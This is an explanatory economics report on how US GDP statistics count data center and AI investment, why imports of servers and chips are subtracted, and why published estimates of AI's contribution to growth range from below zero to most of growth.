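# Measuring what AI investment adds to economic growth, and which indicators would signal transformative AI

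## How does GDP count the money spent on a data center?

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the goods, services and structures that an economy produces in a given period. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, compiles it for the United States every quarter. In 2025 and 2026, technology companies spent very large sums in the country on data centers, the buildings full of servers on which they train and run artificial intelligence (AI), and economists tried to estimate how much of US growth came from that spending. Their estimates range from below zero to most of the growth, even though nearly all of them start from BEA's figures. Much of the spread comes from accounting choices, such as how to treat servers made abroad. The same accounts also bear on whether official statistics would show in time that AI had begun to change the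 economy as deeply as the Industrial Revolution did.

### Spending, imports and double counting

BEA's *Chapter 2* (2019), the part of the agency's handbook on basic concepts, describes three routes to GDP. The most familiar one adds up spending:

GDP = C + I + G + (X − M)

C is consumption, meaning what households buy. I is private investment, which covers new buildings, equipment, software, research and housing, plus any change in the stock of unsold goods. G is government spending, X is exports and M is imports.

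The minus sign in front of imports causes a lot of confusion. It removes foreign production that the other items in the equation already include, so it isn't evidence that imports slow the economy. The St. Louis Fed's *How Do Imports Affect GDP?* (2018) gives the example of a household that buys an imported car for $30,000. BEA adds $30,000 under C and subtracts $30,000 under M, which leaves GDP unchanged because nobody in the United States built the car. If an American dealer earned a margin on the sale, the price in C exceeds the import value in M, and the margin stays in GDP.

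The entry that offsets imports can also appear in inventories. In an example from BEA, $500 of imports goes straight into warehouses, so inventory investment and imports each rise by $500 and GDP does not change. Similarly, if a company imports servers in March and installs them in June, they are recorded in inventories in March, and in June inventories fall as equipment investment rises. GDP is unchanged both times, but an analyst who compares only equipment investment with imports will see a drag in the first quarter and a boost in the second.

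The handbook also calculates GDP by adding up each industry's value added, which is its sales minus the intermediate inputs it buys. An intermediate input is something a producer buys and uses up in making another product, whereas a final good goes to its last user or into investment. BEA gives the example of the tires on a new car. The car's price already includes the tires, so also counting the tire plant's sale to the car plant would count them twice. In 2007, the total sales of all American industries came to $26.2 trillion, while GDP was $14.5 trillion.

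Whatever a buyer pays for domestic output becomes someone's income or a tax. The remaining method therefore adds up wages, profits, depreciation, and taxes on production less subsidies to get gross domestic income (GDI). GDI equals GDP in principle, but BEA builds the two from different source data, so they differ by a "statistical discrepancy". BEA generally considers the spending data more reliable, though it also publishes the average of GDP and GDI because several studies found that the average tracks growth better.

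### A $100 data center

Now take a company that spends $100 on a data center, of which $60 goes on imported servers and $40 on domestic construction, wiring and installation. BEA adds the whole $100 to investment and subtracts $60 as imports, which leaves $40 in GDP. The other two routes lead to the same place: American builders and their suppliers add $40 of value, and they pay it out as $40 of wages, profits and taxes. The $100 is the project's gross contribution to GDP and the $40 is its net contribution. (The example assumes that the builders use no foreign steel or cable. Real builders do, and economists disagree about how much to subtract for imports of every kind.)

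The company's money goes to several different lines of the accounts.

| What the company pays for | Where BEA records it |
|---|---|
| The building | Investment, under structures |
| Servers | Investment, under equipment ("computers and peripheral equipment"), with an offsetting entry under imports if they come from abroad |
| Networking gear | Investment, under equipment ("communication equipment"), with the same offset |
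| Software | Investment, under intellectual property products |
| Research and development | Investment, under intellectual property products |
| Electricity | An intermediate input, with no final-spending entry of its own |

Everything in the investment rows is a fixed asset, which BEA's *Chapter 6* (2019) defines as an asset used in production repeatedly or continuously for more than a year. An older edition of the chapter counts built-in equipment such as plumbing, heating and elevators as part of the structure, so part of a data center's cooling plant probably counts as part of the building too.

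The software and research rows are fairly new. BEA began counting software as investment in 1999 and research and development in 2013. Before 2013, it treated a company's research budget as a running cost that added nothing to GDP directly. If the AI boom had come in 2010, the first official figures would have left out much of the laboratories' work.

GDP includes electricity through the price of the product it helps to make. *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence*, a BEA working paper (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2025), gives the example of a telephone company that pays $100 for a customer-service program that uses AI. The software firm spends $20 on inputs such as rent, electricity and repairs. GDP rises by $100, the price of the finished program. The software firm's value added is $80, and its suppliers' is $20.

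AI services can likewise be counted only as part of other products. In another of the paper's examples, a software designer pays $25 for three months' use of an AI code generator and then sells a custom program for $100. GDP is $100, not $125, because the accounts record only the software as a final purchase. The AI provider contributes $25 of that value and the designer $75. A household that paid $25 for a similar subscription would add $25 to consumption. The distinction between an asset and a running cost is important for AI because so much of the spending is hard to classify as one or the other.

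### From a level to a growth rate

The $40 in the example is an amount of GDP. Growth depends on how such amounts change from one period to the next, and BEA makes two adjustments before it publishes a growth rate.

Nominal, or current-dollar, GDP values output at the prices of the day. To get real GDP, BEA divides out inflation using price indexes called deflators. If a new model of a product does more than the old one, BEA counts the improvement as extra quantity, which has a large effect on the figures for computers. In the third quarter of 2026, nominal GDP rose 6.2 percent and real GDP rose 4.3 percent, with rising prices accounting for the difference, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026).

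The other adjustment is to express the change at an annual rate, the growth that would result if the quarter's pace lasted a full year. In BEA's example, a component rises from $100 to $105 in one quarter. That 5 percent increase, compounded over four quarters, becomes 1.05⁴ − 1, or 21.6 percent. So the 4.3 percent for the third quarter of 2026 means that the economy was about 1.1 percent larger than three months before. BEA also revises these figures after publication. Its first estimate for that quarter was 3.4 percent, which it raised to 4.3 mainly because of higher figures for investment and consumer spending. Real GDI rose 4.4 percent, close to the revised number.

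To say how much of a growth rate belongs to one component, economists use its contribution to growth, in percentage points. A good approximation is

contribution ≈ (component's share of nominal GDP in the previous period) × (component's real growth rate)

For imports, the result is subtracted. BEA's exact formula values the change in a component's quantity at the average of the old and new prices, after removing general inflation from the new ones, and divides by the previous period's GDP valued the same way. Contributions calculated this way add up to total growth, whereas simply subtracting inflation-adjusted dollar amounts may not give contributions that do. BEA warns in particular against judging the importance of computers by their inflation-adjusted dollar levels, which overstate it because computer output has grown fast while prices fell sharply. The share in the formula therefore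 has to be the nominal one.

In an economy with a GDP of $10,000 last year, companies built one data center that year for $100. This year they build two at $100 each. Data center investment was 1 percent of GDP and grew by 100 percent, so its gross contribution to growth is 1 percentage point. Spending on imported servers also doubled, from $60 to $120. It was 0.6 percent of GDP, so its growth subtracts 0.6 points and leaves a net contribution of 0.4 points.

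Suppose companies build two more data centers next year. GDP again includes $80 of domestic data center work, but the contribution to growth is zero because spending hasn't changed. If they go back to building one, the contribution turns negative. An investment boom adds to growth only while spending keeps rising, no matter how high it already is.

In *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (2026), Federal Reserve Board economists Soto, Thieu and Allen apply a version of this formula to real data. They add up investment in software, data centers, power facilities and computer equipment, then adjust for net exports of computers and parts. They multiply the trade figures by the share of capital goods in combined imports and exports of capital and consumer goods, because some imported computers go to households. For the first quarter of 2026, when the economy grew at an annual rate of 2.1 percent,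 they estimate a contribution of about 0.73 percentage points, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). Axios also reports that net imports of computers, peripherals and parts reduced growth by 0.45 points. Adding all of that back would bring the contribution to nearly 1.2 points.

Even 0.73 points is an accounting share. It does not measure how fast the economy would have grown without AI, because the builders, electricity and money might have gone into something else.

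### Why the accounts have no line for AI

BEA does not publish a figure for AI investment, so Soto and colleagues had to choose their own categories. AI cuts across BEA's classifications of industries, assets and products. BEA's director, Arora (2026), wrote that official statistics have no AI industry because production of AI is spread across sectors. Highfill and colleagues do not regard AI as a type of asset either. They count the research behind it, the machinery that makes the chips, and the software that contains it as the assets. The tables in which BEA tracks what each industry makes and who buys it are detailed enough to list three kinds of powered circular saw blade separately, but they have no entry for AI alone.

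Analysts therefore use proxies, all of which include spending unrelated to AI. "Computers and peripheral equipment" includes ordinary office machines, and power facilities include electrical works for factories and utilities. Soto and colleagues leave out communication equipment, a category that covers data centers' networking gear but also mobile phones and broadcasting equipment. The research group Epoch AI instead counts only computer spending above the earlier trend, adds the Census Bureau's figures for data center construction, and makes its own estimate for networking. Counting only the spending above trend deals with the office computers, but it requires guessing how much companies would have spent on computers anyway.

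BEA could build a satellite account, a supplementary set of statistics for an activity that the standard industries do not isolate, as it has done for tourism and outdoor recreation. It would have to decide which products count as AI and then find the AI share of each. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026), in *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP*, note that it is debatable even whether data center construction belongs in such an account, and that official trade data mix AI chips with other chips. They expect that BEA would have to get much of the data from private sources or company reports, because changing the government's own surveys would take many years. Arora (2026) announced in June that BEA would release experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy within the year.

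### Three meanings of "AI's contribution"

That announcement was about the production of AI, which is a different quantity from Soto and colleagues' 0.73 points. "AI's contribution to the economy" can mean any of three things.

One way AI adds to GDP is through investment demand, which is spending on buildings, servers and software, as in the data center example. This spending counts toward GDP when companies build and install, whether or not anyone ever finds a profitable use for the equipment.

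Another measure is the value added by the firms that produce AI, which is what they earn from selling it minus what they spend on inputs. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, treat the AI sector as one entity and estimate its nominal GDP at about $250 billion in 2025, under 1 percent of the American economy. After adjusting for quality, they estimate that the sector's output is growing at roughly 2,600 percent a year. That growth rate can depend heavily on the price index used to make the adjustment.

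People can also mean the output that the rest of the economy gains by using AI, as when the software designer with the $25 code generator finishes two programs in the time that one used to take. No line in the accounts can show whether AI caused such a gain. Highfill and colleagues expect these gains to end up in the designer's profits, where nobody can separate them from other profits, so economists have to look for them in productivity. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), also at the Federal Reserve Board, find in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that data center investment has climbed sharply and that the makers of AI models now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output, but that the effects on aggregate productivity still appear small.

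Adding the three together would count some output twice. The designer's $25, for example, is both revenue for the AI provider and part of the price of a program that counts as investment in the accounts. The three also come at different times. A data center adds to investment demand during construction, to AI firms' value added once they sell its computing power, and to other firms' output only after those firms learn to use it.

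The timing matters to forecasters who watch for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Many of them express this as a threshold for sustained economic growth. A related term is takeoff, the period in which AI capability or output accelerates sharply, for instance because AI speeds up AI research. Transformative AI would eventually have to show up in the output of the firms that make or use it, whereas investment demand can stay high for years on expectations alone.

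## Why do estimates for the same economy run from below zero to most of growth?

The best-known estimate comes from Harvard economist Jason Furman, who calculated in September 2025 that investment in information-processing equipment and software had supplied 92 percent of US growth in the first half of that year, as Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1%*. Goldman Sachs economists put AI investment's net contribution for the whole of 2025 at basically zero, because imports cancelled it out. Morningstar's *5 myths about AI’s economic impact, and what the data actually shows* disputes the Goldman view and estimates 0.4 percentage points for the same year, or 0.6 after correcting for equipment that Morningstar thinks BEA undermeasures. Economics newsletter writer Joseph Politano estimated 0.2 points.

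In *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth*, Rubinton and Patro (2026) measured AI's contribution in the first three quarters of 2025 for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. An anonymous research note, *Signal Briefing / SB-2026-009* (2026), gives their result as 0.97 percentage points. In *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, Knightley (2026) of the bank ING calculated three different figures for the second quarter of 2026.

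The table lists these next to the estimate by Soto and colleagues for the first quarter of 2026. Some authors published only percentage points and others only a share of growth. The sign ≈ marks a conversion from one to the other, using growth of 1.6 percent for the first half of 2025, 2.5 percent for the first three quarters, and about 2 percent for both all of 2025 and the year to mid-2026.

| Estimate | Period | Spending counted | Imports subtracted? | Percentage points | Share of growth |
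|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furman | First half of 2025 | Information-processing equipment, software | No | ≈1.5 | 92% |
| Rubinton and Patro | First three quarters of 2025 | The same, plus research and development and data center construction | No | 0.97 | ≈39% |
| Goldman Sachs | 2025 | AI-related investment | Yes | About 0 | About 0 |
| Politano | 2025 | AI-related investment | Yes | 0.2 | ≈10% |
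| Morningstar | 2025 | Data center equipment and structures, AI services recorded as investment | Yes | 0.4 (0.6 corrected) | ≈20% (over 25%) |
| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | Software, data centers, power facilities, computers | Yes | 0.73 | ≈35% |
| Knightley, broad | Year to second quarter of 2026 | All information-processing equipment, software, data centers | No | ≈1.0 | 50% |
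| Knightley, core | Same | Computers, software | No | ≈0.9 | 44% |
| Knightley, net | Same | Core, minus net imports of computers and chips | Yes | ≈0.7 | 36% |

Much of the spread comes from how estimates treat imports. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), for example, find in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* that the contribution shrinks when they subtract imported hardware. But imports can't explain all of the spread. Neither Furman nor Rubinton and Patro subtracted them, and Rubinton and Patro counted more kinds of spending, yet their share was less than half as large as Furman's.

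### Which categories count as AI

Information-processing equipment includes far more than servers. Knightley objects to counting medical instruments, photocopiers and printers, and prefers to count only computers and peripherals, plus software. This narrower measure still includes ordinary office computers, which Knightley cannot separate out.

How much this matters varies by quarter. BEA's *Contributions to Percent Change in Real Private Fixed Investment* gives the amount that each type of asset adds to growth in investment by businesses and homebuilders. Fixed investment was 17.9 percent of GDP in the second quarter of 2024 (Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2024), so multiplying these figures by 0.179 gives approximate points of GDP growth, though the share may have moved a little since. By this method, information-processing equipment added about 0.9 points in the first quarter of 2025 and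 0.2 in the second. Computers and peripherals alone added 0.48 and 0.38, according to BEA's *Contributions to percent change in real gross domestic product*. Switching to the narrower category would therefore have roughly halved the equipment figure for the first quarter but raised it for the second, when spending on other information-processing equipment must have fallen.

Software contributed 0.41 and 0.58 points in those two quarters, up from less than 0.1 in each of the previous three, according to BEA's software series as of September 2025. Knightley assumes that AI accounts for most of the increase. The timing makes that plausible, but the category also covers payroll systems, databases and all other software that companies buy or write for themselves. Leaving software out for that reason removes slightly more than half of the combined contribution of computers and software.

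Rubinton and Patro's four categories, which Wells (2026) lists in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, also include research and development, which covers drug trials and car design as well as the work of AI laboratories. Data center construction is much easier to attribute to AI, but it makes little difference to the total because most of the money goes on the computers inside. Soto and colleagues add power facilities. Morningstar objects to the zero estimate partly because it omits structures, equipment other than computers, and the AI services that the national accounts record as investment.

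In the first quarter of 2026, the choice of categories changed the estimate by about 0.2 points, while subtracting imports changed it by 0.45. Information-processing equipment and software together added about 1.4 points to growth, a figure converted from BEA's combined series. The categories that Soto and colleagues chose added nearly 1.2 points before subtracting imports.

### All spending, or only the spending above trend

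These figures count the whole increase in each category, although companies were already buying plenty of computers and software before the boom. An alternative is to count only the spending beyond what they would have spent anyway.

Epoch AI extends the 2015 to 2022 trend in computer investment as a share of GDP to the present and attributes everything above that trend to AI. *Estimating Aggregate Data Center Investment with Project-level Data* (Brandsaas, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach and checks BEA's computer figures against data on individual building projects. Epoch AI also finds that, since mid-2023, computer investment has closely followed both Nvidia's sales to American customers and net imports of graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI work. This makes it plausible that most of the excess is AI.

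BEA's category for networking gear is too broad to show a clear signal, so Epoch AI instead works backward from the accounts of one supplier, Arista. In the third quarter of 2025, Arista had 19 percent of the world market for data center Ethernet switches, which implies that the whole market was worth about $36 billion a year. Epoch AI assigns 70 percent of that to the United States, then adds an estimate for a rival type of switch that Nvidia sells.

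S&P Global also compares spending with a trend, from 2011 to 2022, but reports the effect on the level of GDP. It found that above-trend spending on data centers, power construction, information-processing equipment, software and research made GDP about half a percent larger in the second quarter of 2025. That difference built up over the two and a half years since 2022, so it amounts to about 0.2 points of growth a year, which is the figure to compare with Furman's 1.5 points, rather than the half percent.

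Applying the same idea to growth means subtracting the baseline's own growth. From 2015 to 2022, information-processing equipment and software added about 0.35 points a year to GDP growth, again using the rough conversion from BEA's combined series. From the start of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026, they added nearly 1 point on average. A little over a third of the recent contribution would count as normal, leaving about 0.6 points for the boom.

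The estimate depends on which years the analyst treats as normal. In 2023, a weak year for equipment, the two categories added only about 0.14 points. Using that year as the baseline would add 0.2 points to AI's estimated contribution, as much as Politano's entire estimate.

Soto and colleagues also warn that baselines become less reliable over time as other trends affect the comparison, and the error could go in either direction. Epoch AI notes that some of the excess over the baseline may be ordinary computer purchases that happened to grow, but also that companies may be cutting back on ordinary computers to pay for AI, which would make the method understate AI spending.

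### Quarters and years

Furman and Knightley also measure growth over different intervals. Furman's half-year figure uses quarterly growth at an annual rate. Knightley compares each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier, which gives the last four quarters roughly equal weight. Estimates for "2025" usually compare average GDP over the four quarters of 2025 with the average over 2024.

That last method weights the quarters unevenly. A rise in the first quarter of 2025 lifts all four quarters of the year, so it counts in full. A rise in the fourth quarter lifts only one of them. Rises during 2024 count as well, because they meant that the economy entered 2025 above its average level for 2024. If *a* stands for a component's contribution in each quarter at an annual rate, then approximately:

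2025 contribution ≈ ¼ × [¼*a*(Q2 2024) + ½*a*(Q3 2024) + ¾*a*(Q4 2024) + *a*(Q1 2025) + ¾*a*(Q2 2025) + ½*a*(Q3 2025) + ¼*a*(Q4 2025)]

The ¼ in front undoes the annual rate.

Information-processing equipment added about 0.9, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.7 points in the four quarters of 2025, an average of 0.5. In BEA's annual series, however, it added only 0.37 points for the calendar year. The formula explains most of the gap. The four quarters of 2025 contribute about 0.34 points to the annual figure, and the rest comes from 2024. The strong fourth quarter adds just 0.04 points to 2025 because most of its effect falls in 2026.

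Calendar-year estimates for 2025 are therefore low partly because of arithmetic, including Politano's 0.2 points, Morningstar's 0.4, and probably the 0.4 in Oxford Economics' *US AI Tracker* (2026). Furman's window raised his estimate because it included the jump of early 2025 at its full annual rate and stopped before the third quarter, when equipment and software added only about 0.4 points. Rubinton and Patro's figure is lower than Furman's, despite the extra categories, mainly because it includes that quarter.

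### Why a share balloons when growth is weak

The third quarter of 2025 also had much faster growth, and that pulled Rubinton and Patro's share down further. A share of growth is a fraction:

share = contribution ÷ GDP growth

The same contribution from investment is a larger share of growth when total growth is lower. When Furman did the calculation, BEA's figures showed GDP shrinking at a 0.6 percent annual rate in the first quarter of 2025 and growing at 3.8 percent in the second, rates repeated in Fox Business' *US economy grew much faster than expected in the third quarter*. The average is 1.6 percent. Equipment and software's 92 percent share of that is about 1.47 points, which leaves the 0.1 that Furman reported for the rest of the economy. Equipment and software were only 4 percent of GDP, so they must have grown at an annual rate of around 37 percent to contribute that much.

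If AI investment had been the same but the rest of the economy had done better, so that GDP grew by 3 percent, the contribution would still have been 1.47 points, but the share would have been 1.47 ÷ 3, or 49 percent. With the same AI investment and GDP growth of only 1 percent, the share would have been 147 percent. Furman's number is striking mostly because everything else was growing so little. Lichtenberg's article also quotes an estimate from Morgan Stanley Wealth Management that data center spending was adding roughly 1 point to growth. That estimate doesn't suggest a near standstill without AI, but it is within half a point of Furman's figure.

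BEA's later data show the same thing with actual figures. The table below shows how many percentage points information-processing equipment and software together added to GDP growth, without subtracting imports. Most of the growth rates are revised figures from Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. Those for the third quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 are earlier figures.

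| Quarter | GDP growth (annual rate) | Equipment and software, points | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 0.1% | 1.3 | About 13 times growth |
| Q2 2025 | 4.0% | 1.0 | 24% |
| Q3 2025 | 4.3% | 0.4 | 9% |
| Q4 2025 | 0.2% | 0.7 | About 3.6 times growth |
| Q1 2026 | 2.1% | 1.4 | 66% |
| Q2 2026 | 2.2% | 0.5 | 24% |
| Q3 2026 | 4.3% | 1.5 | 34% |

In the third quarter of 2026, equipment and software added about as many percentage points to growth as in Furman's calculation, but that was a third of growth instead of nearly all of it. They contributed almost twice as much in the second quarter of 2025 as in the second quarter of 2026, but their share of growth was the same. The share for the first quarter of 2025 is close to meaningless because a growth rate that rounds to 0.1 percent could be anything from 0.05 to 0.15 percent, so the contribution was somewhere between 9 and 27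 times growth.

The revised data also lower the 92 percent share to a little under 60 percent. In those data, growth averaged about 2 percent in the first half of 2025, and equipment and software contributed roughly 1.2 points.

A share of growth is also misleading because some contributions are negative, so the positive ones can add up to more than 100 percent. In the second quarter of 2024, GDP grew by 3.0 percent. Consumer spending contributed 1.90 points and private investment 1.47, together 112 percent of growth. Government spending added more, and trade subtracted enough to bring the total back down to 3.0. So if AI investment supplies half of growth, the other positive contributions can still add up to more than half. Percentage points avoid both problems and are better for comparing quarters or estimates.

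### Three answers from one dataset

Knightley's estimates for the second quarter of 2026 use the same period and growth rate and differ only in how they define AI investment. The broadest definition counts all information-processing equipment, software and data center construction, which accounted for 50.2 percent of growth over the year. Counting only computers and peripherals as equipment lowers the share to 44 percent, and subtracting net imports of computers, peripherals and semiconductors lowers it further to 36 percent. Knightley considers the last figure the fairest but still somewhat too high, because some of the computers and software have nothing to do with AI, and settles on about a third.

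The definition affects the trend as well as the level. Knightley also averages each measure over the past four quarters and gets 46.6 percent for the broad version, 43.3 for the core version and 37 for the net one. AI's share of growth in the second quarter was above its recent average on the broad definition but slightly below it on the net definition. Commentators could therefore have used Knightley's charts to report either that the economy was becoming more dependent on AI or that it was becoming less so.

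The official figures for the third quarter of 2026 allow an even wider range. Alongside the 4.3 percent growth in GDP, BEA reported on November 25 that final sales to private domestic purchasers (consumer spending plus private fixed investment) grew at 5.8 percent. That measure is a popular gauge of underlying demand, but it leaves out trade, so it counts imported servers in full.

Investment in information-processing equipment rose at a 37.4 percent rate in the third quarter, software at 9.6 percent and research and development at 7.5 percent, according to the first estimate in October (Wiseman, 2026, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*). *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) attaches the same 37.4 percent to "computers and related equipment", which readers could easily mistake for the narrower category. In the revised data, equipment and software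 added 8.21 points to the growth of fixed investment, the most in any quarter since the series began in 1947. The next two highest figures are for the first quarters of 2026 and 2025.

That is the source of the table's two gross figures, 1.5 points and 34 percent. *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), by the economist Menzie Chinn on his blog Econbrowser, uses data from the same release to compare investment in computers and software with imports of computers, peripherals and semiconductors. It finds that the two were about equal, so by that count the net contribution was close to zero.

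An analyst who accepts Chinn's import figure but excludes software as too loosely connected to AI would get a number below zero, because that removes the contribution of rising software investment. Adding data center and power station construction, which Chinn's sum omits, would raise the number. Adding inventories might also raise it, because Chinn's sum subtracts any imported servers that were still in warehouses at the end of September. James Hamilton, writing about the first estimate in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), named inventories as the big difference from the previous quarter.

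## How much should be subtracted for imported servers and chips?

BEA publishes figures for investment in computers and for imports of computers, but it doesn't record which imported machines went into which investment. Soto and colleagues point out that the trade figures in the national accounts don't separate goods that businesses install from goods that households buy. Imported computers might go to a data center, an insurance office or an electronics shop. Economists estimating AI's net contribution to growth therefore have to decide which imports to subtract, and they have made different choices.

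### Matching imports to investment

Customs records are more detailed than the national accounts, but they classify goods by type rather than use. *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom*, by the Federal Reserve Board economists de Soyres, Haag and colleagues (2026), describes how poorly the customs codes fit AI. One international code covers both AI chips and many other integrated circuits. A more specific American code covers graphics processing units, but the imports recorded under it are far too small to match the number of chips the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes for Nvidia. A plausible reason is that most of these chips arrive on circuit boards or inside servers.

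Countries also classify the same goods differently. In July 2025, the United States and Taiwan both reported about $13 billion of trade in three categories that cover servers, graphics cards and parts. The United States recorded most of it in the category for processing units, whereas Taiwan recorded more in each of the other two. De Soyres and colleagues avoid this problem by adding the three categories together, but the total still includes some goods unrelated to AI.

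Timing also complicates the subtraction. In the first quarter of 2025, imports of computers and peripherals grew at an annual rate of 236 percent, while investment in them grew at 104 percent, according to Carpinelli and colleagues. Goldman Sachs analysts thought companies were buying early to avoid tariffs, Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *AI has added $160 billion to ‘true GDP’ since 2022*.

BEA counts servers in warehouses as inventories, so estimates that compare imports only with equipment investment are too low for the quarter when servers are imported and stored, and too high for later quarters, when they leave the warehouse. Averaging over several quarters removes most of this error, unless inventories keep growing throughout.

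### Estimates after subtracting imports

Carpinelli and colleagues at the Bank of Italy subtract imports of technology goods from the contribution of information-processing equipment and software to GDP growth. This lowers the contribution in the first quarter of 2025 from above 1 percentage point to almost 0.3 points. The net contribution was 0.6 points in the second quarter and 0.2 in the third, and it made up about 20 percent of GDP growth over the nine months. The consulting firm EY, which also adjusted for trade in intellectual property, got an average of 0.4 points for the first half of the year, close to the Bank of Italy economists' average for the same period.

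Carpinelli and colleagues also try a method that needs no import figures. They sum the value added by computer manufacturers, data processing firms and computer systems designers, which leaves out foreign production. These industries contributed about 0.5 points in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.7 in the second. The figures include a lot of ordinary IT work and services from existing data centers, so they don't measure quite the same thing as investment. Still, the gap between the two methods is larger in the first quarter, when early buying would have pushed the import-based figure down.

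To exclude household purchases, Soto and colleagues weight computer trade by the share that is capital goods, calculated separately for imports and exports. Axios reports that they estimate AI-related investment added about 0.75 percentage points to growth in the fourth quarter of 2025 and net imports subtracted 0.61. The remaining 0.14 points is far below their estimate of 0.73 for the following quarter.

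The weight is crude because it comes from trade in all kinds of capital and consumer goods, including aircraft, machine tools, clothes and toys. If the weight were 60 percent, for example, the method would subtract only 60 cents for every extra dollar of imported computers, even if all the extra computers were servers that no household would buy. Subtracting the full dollar would then have taken off about 1 point instead of 0.61 in the fourth quarter of 2025, and the net contribution would have been about −0.3. Servers account for much of the recent growth in computer imports, so the method probably subtracts too little.

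Goldman's estimate of about zero for 2025 comes from its chief economist, Jan Hatzius, according to Gizmodo's *AI Added ‘Basically Zero’ to US Economic Growth Last Year*. His team had earlier estimated that AI raised measured GDP by only $45 billion between 2022 and September 2025, or about 0.1 percentage points of growth a year.

Economists can also avoid the matching problem by assuming what share of each kind of spending is imported. Furman (2026) does this in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* for the amount by which spending on computers, communication equipment and data center construction exceeds its 2015 to 2022 trend. He assumes an import share close to 90 percent for computers, 80 percent for communication equipment and about 10 percent for construction, or 75 percent overall. By the third quarter of 2026, this extra spending had reached 1.3 percent of GDP, of which about 1 percentage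 point was imported equipment.

That leaves about 0.3 percent of GDP for domestic production. Furman dates the boom from mid-2024, so this adds roughly 0.15 percentage points to growth a year, about a tenth of the contribution behind his 92 percent figure. Most of the difference comes from subtracting imports and from measuring over two years instead of one strong half-year. If imports made up 85 percent of the spending instead of the assumed 75, domestic production would fall to 0.2 percent of GDP. Furman thinks the true import share could be higher than he assumes.

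### Why two estimates for late 2025 have opposite signs

Eli Nir of the investment bank TD Securities found that AI reduced growth by almost 0.6 points in the same quarter for which Soto and colleagues found a small positive contribution. His figures, quoted in FXStreet's *US GDP*, show that almost all of the difference between the two estimates comes from trade.

| Fourth quarter of 2025 | Soto and colleagues | TD Securities |
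|---|---|---|
| Contribution of investment | +0.75 | +0.7 |
| Contribution of trade | −0.61 | −1.3 |
| Net contribution | +0.14 | −0.6 |
| Goods in the trade figure | Computers, peripherals and parts | Computers and semiconductors |

Nir estimates that fixed investment would have fallen by 1.3 percent without AI, but it rose by 2.6 percent. Because fixed investment is about 18 percent of GDP, that 3.9-point difference amounts to 0.7 points of GDP growth.

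Nir subtracts imported semiconductors, which Soto and colleagues leave out. This is reasonable, since official GDP subtracts them too. But many of these chips go into cars, phones and factory equipment, so subtracting all of them from AI's contribution makes it look too low. Soto and colleagues' weight pushes their estimate up.

Nir also appears to subtract imports without adding back exports, which would count some chips twice. Many chips travel from Asia to the United States, then to Mexico for assembly into servers, and then back to the United States, according to Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026). Suppose a chip enters the country at $40,000, leaves for Mexico at the same price, and returns inside a server worth $50,000. Imports are $90,000 and exports are $40,000, so net imports are $50,000, the price of the server. Subtracting only the imports would take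 $90,000 from an investment of $50,000.

US exports of computers and peripherals rose from about $50 billion a year in 2023 to over $150 billion in 2026, and Epoch AI attributes most of the increase to re-exports of foreign-made goods. Imports rose even more, from around $150 billion before 2024 to nearly $600 billion.

The two estimates may also use different versions of the data. Nir used BEA's first estimate of GDP growth for the quarter, 1.4 percent, which BEA published on February 20, 2026 (Government of Nova Scotia, *US GDP 2025 Q4 and Annual (Advanced Estimate)*, 2026). BEA later cut that to 0.2 percent. But revisions probably don't explain much of the disagreement, since the investment figures are nearly identical.

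The net contribution for that quarter is probably between the two, and could well be slightly below zero. Even if it was negative, trade as a whole added 0.1 points to growth in the first estimate, according to RBC. If imports of computers and semiconductors subtracted 1.3 points, the rest of trade must have added about 1.4.

Nir's estimate for 2025 as a whole is about zero, because AI investment had grown faster than the related imports in the first three quarters. Goldman's estimate is the same. Averaging Carpinelli and colleagues' results for those quarters with Soto and colleagues' 0.14 points for the fourth gives roughly 0.3 points. Even by the methods that give higher estimates, AI investment's net contribution to official growth in 2025 was small.

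### The gains in Taiwan and Korea

Imported equipment adds to GDP in the countries that make it. Hatzius said that much American AI investment "adds to Taiwanese GDP, and it adds to Korean GDP". In the second quarter of 2025, Taiwan's exports of AI-related products to the United States equaled roughly 14 percent of its GDP, according to de Soyres and colleagues. Taiwan gains less than that, because its companies import some of the parts. Korea mostly supplies memory chips. Samsung and SK Hynix make about 70 percent of the world's DRAM, a type of memory that AI servers use in large quantities.

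Servers often reach the United States from a third country. Carpinelli and colleagues find that American server imports almost doubled from a year earlier in the first three quarters of 2025 and came largely from Mexico and Vietnam. Mexico mostly assembles equipment for American buyers, largely from Taiwanese parts, so its exports include a lot of Taiwanese production. AI-related products rose from 15 percent of American imports in 2023 to 23 percent by 2025, according to research by Michael Waugh of the Minneapolis Fed that Axios cites.

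### Nvidia's missing exports

Asian manufacturers receive only part of the price of an imported AI server. A large part goes to Nvidia, a "fabless" American company, which designs chips and pays TSMC and other contractors to make them. Epoch AI argues that US GDP leaves out most of the value that Nvidia adds.

In its example, which uses made-up prices, Nvidia pays foreign contractors $10,000 to make a chip and sells it to a foreign server maker for $40,000. The server maker builds the chip into a server and sells that to an American data center owner for $50,000. The contractors and the server maker each add $10,000 of value, and Nvidia adds $30,000.

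| | What BEA records | With Nvidia's value as an export |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | +$50,000 | +$50,000 |
| Exports | $0 | +$30,000 |
| Imports | −$50,000 | −$50,000 |
| Effect on GDP | $0 | +$30,000 |

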